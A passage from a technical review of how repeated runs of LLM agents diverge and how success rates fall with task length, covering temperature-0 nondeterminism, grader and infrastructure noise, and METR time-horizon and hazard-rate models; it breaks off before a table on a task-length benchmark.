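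Many of these differences did not show up in the verdict. On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs received the same verdict although their orders differed. Across both models and temperatures there were 38 such cases. The agent failed every run in 36 of them and passed every run in the other two, where the orders differed only in the label next to an identical procedure code. The agents passed 18% to 31% of their runs, so the study shows that weak agents fail in different ways. It has no example of an agent that passed every run of a task while ordering different things.

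Early agreement also appears to be a poor guide to the result in Mehta's data. When a question that a model usually answered correctly was compared with one it usually got wrong, the correctly answered question had higher agreement at step 2 between 49% and 60% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. In Yagubyan's tasks, correctness was clearly related to variation in the choice of tools but not to variation in arguments.

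Deciding which differences matter takes some judgement. *SWE-Trail* (2026), which collects runs for training coding agents, has a language model compare a successful and a failed run of the same task and find the earliest lasting difference relevant to the outcome. The model is told to ignore changes in wording, harmless changes in order and different ways of reading the same information. A difference counts if it changes, for example, which part of the code the agent investigates, the meaning of an edit or the decision to stop. In the Django case, the difference in wording at token 94 would not count, but the first command might, because it limited the search to one file.

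If the model is told which run failed, it could label an ordinary choice a mistake. *SWE-Trail* therefore adds a second check, which gives the model each run up to the point of separation and the next action, but not the result of that action or which run succeeded. This makes the judgement fairer, but it still doesn't measure how much the choice changed the chance of success.

### Whether agreement falls at a constant rate

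Mehta gives the most direct figures on how agreement changes from step to step. On 100 of the questions, pairs of Llama runs agreed 38% of the time at step 1, 27% at step 2 and 13% at step 3. Claude runs agreed 74% of the time at step 2.

Mehta calls this the "action-sequence agreement rate per step", which could mean either the chance that two runs take the same action at that step or the chance that they have taken the same actions up to and including it. Mehta doesn't specify which. Under the second meaning, 38% of pairs of Llama runs took the same first action, 71% of those pairs also matched at step 2 (27/38), and 48% of the pairs that still matched did so again at step 3 (13/27). If the rate had stayed at 38%, only 14% of pairs would still have matched after two steps and 5% after three. Under the first meaning, the figures include pairs that had already diverged, and the share that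 matched at all three steps could be anywhere from zero to 13%.

Neither reading fits the other results in the paper. If 50.5% of Llama's questions diverged by step 2, all ten runs took the same first two actions on the remaining 49.5%. Average agreement should be at least about 49.5% at both steps, but the reported values are 38% and 27%. The smaller sample can't explain this gap, because a random half of the 200 questions would rarely differ from the full set by more than about 7 percentage points. Similarly, if Claude's runs diverged by step 2 on no more than 6% of questions, they should agree at least 94% of the time at that step, but the reported value is 74%.

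The two analyses probably define an action differently. One may compare only tool names, while the other also compares the search text. Until that is clear, Mehta's figures can't be used to estimate a rate of decay, though they suggest that Llama's runs diverge sooner than Claude's.

The clinical study also allows a rough check of whether runs separate at a constant rate. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.05, runs separated on the first turn in 54% of tasks. If they had separated in the same share of the remaining tasks on the next turn, the total would have reached 79% after two turns, but it only ever reached 70%. The rate must have fallen after the first turn, unless many runs ended there. With Qwen3-4B at the same temperature, runs separated on the first turn in 24% of tasks and at some point in 56%. A constant rate would produce that total in three turns, so the results don't rule one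 out for this agent.

A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more consistent as it works, because runs tend to separate first on the tasks where the agent is unsure. The rate can also change because some steps leave more room for variation than others. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same request 20 times with sampling on, two open-ended clinical questions produced between 14 and 20 different responses. A request to read one number from a note produced the same response every time from one model and three different responses from the other.

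Mehta also found that questions with longer runs had more distinct sequences. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, was 0.51 over all four models and 0.74 for Llama alone. A fixed chance of diverging at each step would produce this pattern, and Mehta describes each extra step as another opportunity to diverge. But divergence could also make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into a run of 80. A hard question might also cause both the extra steps and the disagreement. Some of the correlation is automatic, because runs of different lengths are different sequences by definition.

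Multiplying probabilities over a whole run can make ordinary behaviour look very unlikely. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. The original model gave the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own actions. Over a whole successful run, however, the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and original models' probabilities reached about 228. If these are natural logarithms, the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely to produce that run. But many differently worded runs could do the same thing, so the original model may be far more likely to behave in an equivalent way than to produce that exact text.

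### Longer runs

Few of these comparisons involve long runs. Mehta's agents took about five steps per question, Yagubyan's took two or three on most tasks, and the clinical agents had to stop after eight turns. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs were longer, but their analysis of divergence covers only the first token that differed.

Mehta also ran each of the four models five times on 50 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks, with a command line and a temperature of 0.5. This experiment compared the runs' step counts, not their actions. The last column of the table is the mean multiplied by the relative spread.

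| Model | Mean steps | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Approximate standard deviation in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 30.3% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.9 | 68.9% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3 | 17.7% | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8 | 46.8% | 38 |

Claude's runs were about ten times as long as on HotpotQA, and the relative spread in their length rose from 8.2% to 17.7%. Llama's rose from 22.1% to 68.9%. If the length of a run were the sum of many small, independent variations, runs ten times as long would have about a third of the relative spread. The increase suggests that whole runs went differently, perhaps because the agent sometimes gave up early or got stuck in repeated attempts. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, tools and temperature, so length may not be the cause of the increase.

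The four models ranked in the same order of relative spread on both benchmarks, which Mehta takes as evidence that consistency is a stable property of a model. Four models would rank in the same order by chance one time in 24. The scaffold can matter too, as Devstral-2's results in nano-agent and R2E-Gym showed.

Two runs that differ in length must have taken different actions, but their lengths don't show when they first diverged or whether they later did the same things. Runs of the same length might also have no actions in common.

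*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) follows differences for up to 20 steps, but it compares one model in different scaffolds instead of repeated runs of the same agent. It scores how far the agent's beliefs about the task differ between a basic scaffold and each of five others. The average over the five was 0.41 after one step and 0.45 after both eight and 20 steps, so most of the difference was there from the start. One component, the difference in actions, was already near its maximum, so a flat average doesn't show that the agents had stopped diverging.

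Action-by-action comparisons of repeated runs over hundreds of steps are hard to find. They would also need a way to weigh actions by importance. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent takes 98 actions, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, change anything outside the run. A repeat could differ in most of the other 96 actions and still make the same mistake, or match nearly all of them and send the message to the right person.

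## Experiments that separate the sources of variation

Most of the comparisons so far vary several sources of randomness at once, so they show how much runs differ but not why. Other experiments change one source or hold one fixed. Random token sampling is the easiest source to remove, by setting the temperature to 0.

### Why a model at temperature 0 can still vary

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each step rounds 100.4 down. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

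A language model adds up thousands of products to compute the score of each possible token. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the software may split these sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes. Batch-invariant software, which adds in the same order whatever the batch size, would remove this source of variation.

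These tiny differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score, as "search" and "check" presumably did in the Django case. A long run contains thousands of tokens, so at least one near-tie is likely.

Running a model on private servers does not by itself eliminate run-to-run variation. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own hardware and Devstral-2 through its developer's online service, and the scores of all three varied at temperature 0. Switching between server configurations doesn't seem to be the main cause of the variation. In their noise-floor audit, Chen and colleagues recorded the "system fingerprint", a label that some providers return to identify the configuration that handled a request. Repeated runs varied by similar amounts whether or not their fingerprints matched.

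### Coding agents at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 made the coding agents' runs match for longer but did not make their scores more stable, as the table shows. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token rose from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Scaffold | Score at recommended temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
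|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten runs of the benchmark. Four of the six were higher at temperature 0 and two were unchanged, but ten runs are too few to make any single increase statistically clear. The sum of the six variances was 46% higher at temperature 0, with a 95% interval from about 20% lower to about two and a half times as high. Temperature 0 is therefore unlikely to have made the scores much more stable, though it may not have made them less stable either.

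A delay of 51 tokens is small compared with a whole run. If half of all pairs differ by token 56, the chance of diverging is about 1.2% per token, a tenth of what it was at the recommended temperature. Even at that rate, only about four pairs in a million would still match after 1,000 tokens.

Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average by 11 points in nano-agent and by 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's barely changed. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Since these averages count every attempt separately, the benefit must arise within single runs, perhaps because a random choice can get the agent out of a loop of repeated commands.

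The comparison therefore doesn't remove just one source of noise while leaving the agent otherwise unchanged. With a success rate of 34.4%, the standard deviation over 500 independent tasks could be at most 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 points at a success rate of 19.2%. DeepSWE-preview's spread in R2E-Gym was 1.5 points at both temperatures, which was closer to the limit at temperature 0.

### Shorter tasks at low temperature

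Temperature had a larger effect on short tasks. Mehta repeated 20 of the HotpotQA questions five times at each of three temperatures. The table gives the average number of different action sequences in the five runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
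| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

At temperature 0, Claude and Gemini repeated the same actions essentially every time. Shorter runs may explain much of the contrast with the coding agents. Claude averaged about five steps per question, so its 100 runs contained about 500 steps. Even if none of those steps departed from the usual path, the true rate of departures could be as high as 0.6% per step, treating the steps as independent. At that rate, two runs of 53 steps, the average length of Claude's coding runs in the same study, would take different paths 47% of the time. Mehta also compared only actions, so runs with different wording could still count as identical.

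Llama averaged more than two different paths per question at temperature 0, so runs can differ even on short tasks. Llama may more often give two actions nearly equal probability, or its server may have introduced more noise; the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Its average number of paths was slightly lower at temperature 0.3 than at 0, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a path mean little with 20 questions. Each model's average accuracy changed by at most 2 points between temperatures.

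A lower temperature also made outcomes more consistent in the short clinical runs that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied. The verdict changed on about half as many tasks at a temperature of 0.05 as at 0.7. A low temperature may therefore make short runs more consistent but lose this effect over long ones. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so an experiment that varied only run length would be a better test.

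### A natural control in WatchPoint

*WatchPoint* contains an accidental test of how much first attempts vary at temperature 0. Its benchmark, Web-Bench, has 50 web development projects with 20 tasks each, and each task builds on the previous ones. An agent gets two attempts at each task and skips the rest of the project if both fail.

The system under study inspects the website after a failed first attempt and gives the agent feedback for the second. The researchers ran MiniMax M2.7 with and without this feedback. They reason that any difference between the first attempts must be noise, because the feedback comes only afterward. The first attempts had different results on 113 of 980 tasks for MiniMax M2.7 and on 104 of 820 for GLM-5, a second coding model.

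This control is flawed because the tasks come in sequence. If feedback helps the agent pass task 3, the agent continues to task 4, which it may never reach without the feedback, and builds on different code. Some of the 113 flips may therefore be effects of the feedback.

Projects where the researchers turned off feedback in both configurations give a cleaner comparison, and their results still varied a lot. In one project built with Next.js, a website framework, the agent completed half of the tasks in one configuration and none in the other. Yet across all the projects without feedback, second attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in the two configurations, 46.2% and 45.9%. An early failure lowers the total far more than a late one, so two agents equally good at individual tasks can finish with very different totals.

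The 11.5% flip rate also understates the instability, because many of the 980 tasks came after both configurations had already stopped. MiniMax M2.7 passed 18.0% of first attempts without feedback and 16.4% with it. Together with the number of flips, these rates imply that only about two-thirds of the tasks it passed at the first attempt in one configuration were also first-attempt passes in the other.

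*WatchPoint* attributes the variation to the tools. Web server startup times varied, some commands ran past a 60-second limit, and the order of files in folder listings changed between runs. The evidence comes from logs, which can show that a timeout changed what an agent did next but not how often runs would have diverged anyway. Both coding models ran on outside services, so there were probably numerical differences as well. Recording the tools' results once and replaying them in later runs would separate the two causes.

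### Grading the same runs again

When a language model grades the work, some of the variation may come from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a benchmark in which an agent uses images and software tools to help a simulated user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet grades each run against five criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them.

For each of two agents, the researchers graded one fixed set of runs three times. Separately, they repeated the whole process three times, with new runs of the agent and the simulated user.

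| Agent | Standard deviation, same runs regraded | Standard deviation, everything repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 points | 1.21 points |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.79 points | 0.70 points |

Grading alone seems to produce a noticeable share of the spread in scores. A standard deviation of 0.95 points over the benchmark's 258 scenarios corresponds to about 5% of verdicts changing when the grader grades the same run again.

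Subtracting the grader's variance from the total should leave the variance due to the agent and the simulated user. For GPT-5.4 this gives a standard deviation of about 0.75 points (√(1.21² − 0.95²)). For KIMI it gives an impossible negative variance, probably because three repeats are too few. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three scores runs from about half to six times the estimate. If two KIMI runs disagreed on 20% of scenarios, the score would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, but three repeats would show a standard deviation of 0.70 or less about 12% of the time.

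Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources of noise are small compared with the gaps between groups of models. This is reasonable for large gaps, but the data can't show how much of the noise comes from the agent and how much from the grader.

Switching graders changed the results more than rerunning the same grader did. Claude 4.5 Opus passed 48.8% of scenarios with the usual grader and 58.5% with a Qwen model as grader, although the ranking of the agents stayed nearly the same. A team that always uses one grader would not see this difference in its run-to-run variance. A grader can also give consistent results that are wrong. In a sample of 100 runs, the usual grader failed 12 of the 44 that at least two of three human experts passed.

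### Memory limits and server errors

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Engineers ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest gave each task exactly the recommended resources and shut down the task's environment if it exceeded them. The others allowed progressively more, and the last had no limit.

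The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, but that drop doesn't explain the whole gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the runs that had been shut down would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely then raised success by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only another 1.6 points.

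The extra memory made new approaches possible. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing a large set of data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any code, but agents that write the calculations themselves can still succeed. The limit therefore affects which strategies work as well as how often the system crashes.

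The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each.

These figures are differences in average score between settings, not the spread among identical runs. A team that always uses the same limit won't see the 6-point gap when it repeats a benchmark. If it did half of its runs under the strictest setting and half with no limit, the gap alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 3 points. Conditions can also change unintentionally. Anthropic says that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because traffic affected response times, but it did not measure this.

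### Rewording the request

Users often phrase a request differently when they repeat it. Chen and colleagues compared rephrasing with exact repetition on 150 short tool-calling tasks at temperature 0. They made four versions of each request, without changing what the user was asking for, by removing extra spaces, putting labels around it, or starting or ending it with a general instruction to use the tools.

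Each model's average score differed by at most 2 points between versions, but the tasks it passed changed. The table estimates how often two attempts at the same task had different results. The first column is based on the number of tasks whose result changed at least once in ten identical runs, which gives only an upper limit for two of the models. The second is based on the published spread of differences between pairs of versions and shows the value for the median pair.

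| Model | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | at most 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | at most 1.5% | 3.4% |

Attempts with different wordings are also separate runs, so the second column includes ordinary rerun noise. Almost all of the disagreement came from the wording for the smaller Llama model, but rewording may have added nothing for the larger one.

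The rates for repeated runs are far below those of the coding agents at temperature 0, whose score variances imply that 10% to 32% of tasks change outcome between two runs. So the audit's advice that extra reruns add little precision shouldn't be applied to long tasks.

### Why the shares cannot be added

The experiments isolate different things, and most leave other sources in place.

| Comparison | What changed | What else could vary |
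|---|---|---|
| Coding agents at two temperatures | Random draw of tokens, and for one model its ability | Numerical rounding, tools |
| WatchPoint projects without feedback | Nothing intentional | Numerical rounding, tools, timing |
| Repeated grading of fixed runs | The grader's output | Nothing in the run itself |
| Six resource settings | Memory and processing limits | The agent's choices, server load |
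| Reworded requests | The wording | Numerical rounding |

In an agent's run, one source of variation can make another irrelevant, so measuring each source separately and adding the results may not give the total. Adding them works if the sources are independent and each adds its own amount to the score, as random errors in a measurement often do.

Suppose a task has a 50% success rate, and any early change in the text puts the agent on a new trajectory with the same 50% chance. Random sampling alone would produce an outcome variance of 0.25, and so would numerical rounding alone if it changed a token early enough. With both present, the variance would still be 0.25, the maximum for a pass/fail outcome. Each source would appear to cause all of the variation when measured alone, yet removing only one would leave the variance unchanged. The coding results at temperature 0 fit this pattern but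 don't prove it.

Sources of variation can also interact. Suppose an agent installs large packages in half of its runs and writes its own code in the other half. Both approaches succeed with plenty of memory, but only the second succeeds under a tight memory limit, so the results vary. Every run would succeed if the limit were removed or if the agent always wrote its own code. If each source's share is measured by how much variation disappears when that source is removed, both shares are 100% and they add up to 200%.

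A better experiment would switch several sources on and off in every combination and run the agent many times under each. Batch-invariant serving would make it practical to switch off the variation from numerical rounding. At temperature 0, with recorded tool results and otherwise identical software, an agent on such a server should produce the same text every time. Raising the temperature would show how much variation sampling causes by itself. If researchers instead kept the temperature at 0 and reconnected the real tools, any new differences would have to start with the tools.

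## How success changes with task length

The independent-error model predicts that success falls exponentially as a task gets longer. Testing this prediction requires tasks of many lengths and a common scale for length. METR, a research non-profit, measures length by the time a skilled person needs to complete the task.

### METR's time horizons

Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To estimate it, they timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly technical tasks and had agents attempt the same tasks. The horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

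The later version of the test has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data. Each agent typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to these results. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

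*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. No task in the set takes more than 30 hours. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate would drop to half, so the estimate depends on the choice of curve and on a handful of tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the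 publicly available tasks, almost entirely because this removes a small group of research engineering tasks on which it scored high.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

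### A constant hazard

A 50% horizon describes one point on the curve. To predict success at other lengths, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed a model from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. He supposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, and Ord measures each stretch in human minutes. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

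*p*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also determines every other horizon from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth as long. In METR's original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord judged that his curve fitted the results for six agents about as well overall as METR's did, with one parameter instead of two, but he did not test this formally.

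People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the 12-hour prediction as 6.25%, but with a half-life of 1.5 hours, predicted success falls to that level at 6 hours and to only 0.4% at 12, so the gap is much larger than his paper suggests.

### A hazard that falls

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in survival analysis. It has a scale λ and a shape *k*:

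*p*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises with length when *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every agent. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents and about 0.37 for people. The table compares these shapes for three agents (or people) with the same one-hour horizon.

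| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower shape value means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. Newer models had a lower hazard at every task length, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its shape value.

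Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts the typical value of *k* for agents at about 0.6.

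The data don't establish whether the Weibull curve fits better than METR's log-logistic curve. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models, and that the log-logistic fitted slightly better overall. The two are almost the same at moderate success rates, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is one twentieth of the log-logistic value. That ratio depends on how the curves are fitted. If a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 matches a log-logistic curve exactly at 20% and 80% success, their 99% horizons differ only about fourfold.

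Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take a far larger benchmark. METR (2026) estimates that it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The share of broken or wrongly graded tasks would also have to be well below 1%, because if even a perfect agent scored only 98%, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated 80% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Its 50% horizon on METR's older set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. From that figure, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes (289 × 0.322), and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 predicts 44 minutes. METR's own estimate was 27 minutes.

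A Weibull curve with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes has a shape of 0.48, closer to the human value. Ord had expected Hamilton's fit to show this, but it put the shape near that of the other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that the data on any one model may be too noisy. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR's figure is also a less direct measurement than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off one two-parameter curve. Results on tasks of any length can therefore move the 80% horizon. Failures on very easy tasks matter most, because a steep curve gives them a probability near zero and the fit flattens to accommodate them. To test this, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell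 from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on trivial tasks could have widened Opus 4.5's gap in the same way.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Hamilton takes the falling hazard as a sign that agents don't accumulate errors and "in fact they get better over time". METR's data can't show this directly, because METR records only whether each run passed, whereas survival analysis normally follows each patient or machine and records when it fails. The curve compares short tasks with other, longer tasks, so it doesn't show how the risk of failure differs between the tenth and hundredth minutes of a run.

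Ord's 2025 paper raises another explanation in a footnote. Some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time, and averaging over them produces a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant on each one. For example, half of the tasks at every length might be hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half easy, with a half-life of 8 hours.

| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
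|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 8 hours | less than 0.1% | 50% | 25% |

A Weibull curve through the first and last values for all tasks has a shape of 0.53, which is lower than Ord's typical value for agents. Yet on every task in this example, an agent that has not already failed is as likely to fail in the last minute as in the first. The average success rate falls slowly because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half.

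Mixing tasks with different constant hazards always produces a falling hazard overall. Ord's original model therefore predicts a shape below 1 for any varied set of tasks, and the consistency across models that changed his mind could arise because they attempted the same tasks. Ord also points out that the human curve mixes people of different ability, while each model has its own curve. Some of the difference between the shapes of 0.6 and 0.37 may come from this mixing.

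Errors in the human times have a similar effect. A 15-minute task mislabelled as one hour looks like an unusually easy one-hour task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true value, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise by simulation lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. The Weibull shape parameter that links the two horizons rose from 0.49 to 0.63, so label errors may account for part of the apparent fall in hazard. METR warns that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

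The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human completion times, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to fit a flexible curve relating that time to the task's difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. This is probably because the 30-minute tasks in this set aren't much harder for models than the 2-minute ones, rather than because agents have almost no risk of failing during those 28 minutes, as a survival interpretation would suggest.

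The kind of task can also vary with length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in METR's two-to-four-hour range, and *How to game the METR plot* suggests this was because the range held only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show a similar pattern. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks take twice as long, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 21% (0.46²) for them. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation predicts 5% for the longer tasks. The tasks were certainly mixed, since agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training and 25% of the time when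 writing code for running models. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

### What repeated runs reveal

Running each task several times can show how much the tasks vary in difficulty for an agent, since some will always pass and others will always fail if the variation is large. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

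With six runs per task, these proportions imply a flip rate between 11% and 20%. A forecaster who has seen GPT-5 attempt a two-hour task once would therefore predict its next result correctly 80% to 89% of the time, whereas knowing only the task's length allows predictions little better than chance.

Repeated runs can also test whether mixing is enough to explain the falling hazard. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent that passes a task with probability *p* would pass a similar task *k* times as long with probability *p*ᵏ. That is also the chance of passing the original task *k* times in a row. With the same mix of tasks at every length, it follows that

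pass^k at length *t* = pass@1 at length *k* × *t*

In the example with two kinds of task, two runs of a two-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, which is also the success rate for one run of a four-hour task.

GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon six times out of six. Differences in difficulty between tasks alone would therefore predict a success rate of about a third on tasks six times as long. A single constant hazard for all tasks would predict 1.6%, and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 predicts 13%. By this rough calculation, the differences between tasks are more than enough to produce the falling hazard that Hamilton found. If the true rate is nearer 13%, the longer tasks must include a larger share of hard ones, or the hazard must rise over the course of each task. The calculation uses a rounded figure for one model and a narrow range of lengths, but METR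 publishes the results of individual runs, so others could repeat it across many models.

Some reanalyses account for repeated runs. METR tried a curve in which all runs of a task share one success probability, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 between runs. With that correlation and a 50% success rate, all six runs of a task would have the same result on 9% of tasks, far below the two-thirds METR reports for GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian instead give each task its own difficulty, made up of the average for its length, an effect for its family of related tasks and an individual deviation. They also estimate the remaining correlation between runs of the same task by the same model. Their curves predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method did.

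None of this shows when a run goes wrong. To find out, researchers would need tasks with checkpoints in a fixed order and many runs of each task. They could then measure what share of the runs that reach each checkpoint also reach the next. There would be good evidence that runs become less likely to fail as they go on only if that share rose within individual tasks, and even then later stages might just be easier. The addition experiments of Sinha and colleagues came closest to this design because every turn was equally hard. In those experiments, accuracy fell as the run went on unless the model reasoned before each answer.

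### Four lengths and three kinds of work

Khanal and colleagues built a benchmark of 396 tasks to study task length directly. The tasks are divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and among four ranges of how long the tasks take a human. Ten open models attempted each task three times at temperature 0.7 in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. Each task has three to six weighted parts, so a run that finishes only some of them earns partial credit. The table gives the average partial-credit score in the simpler scaffold.

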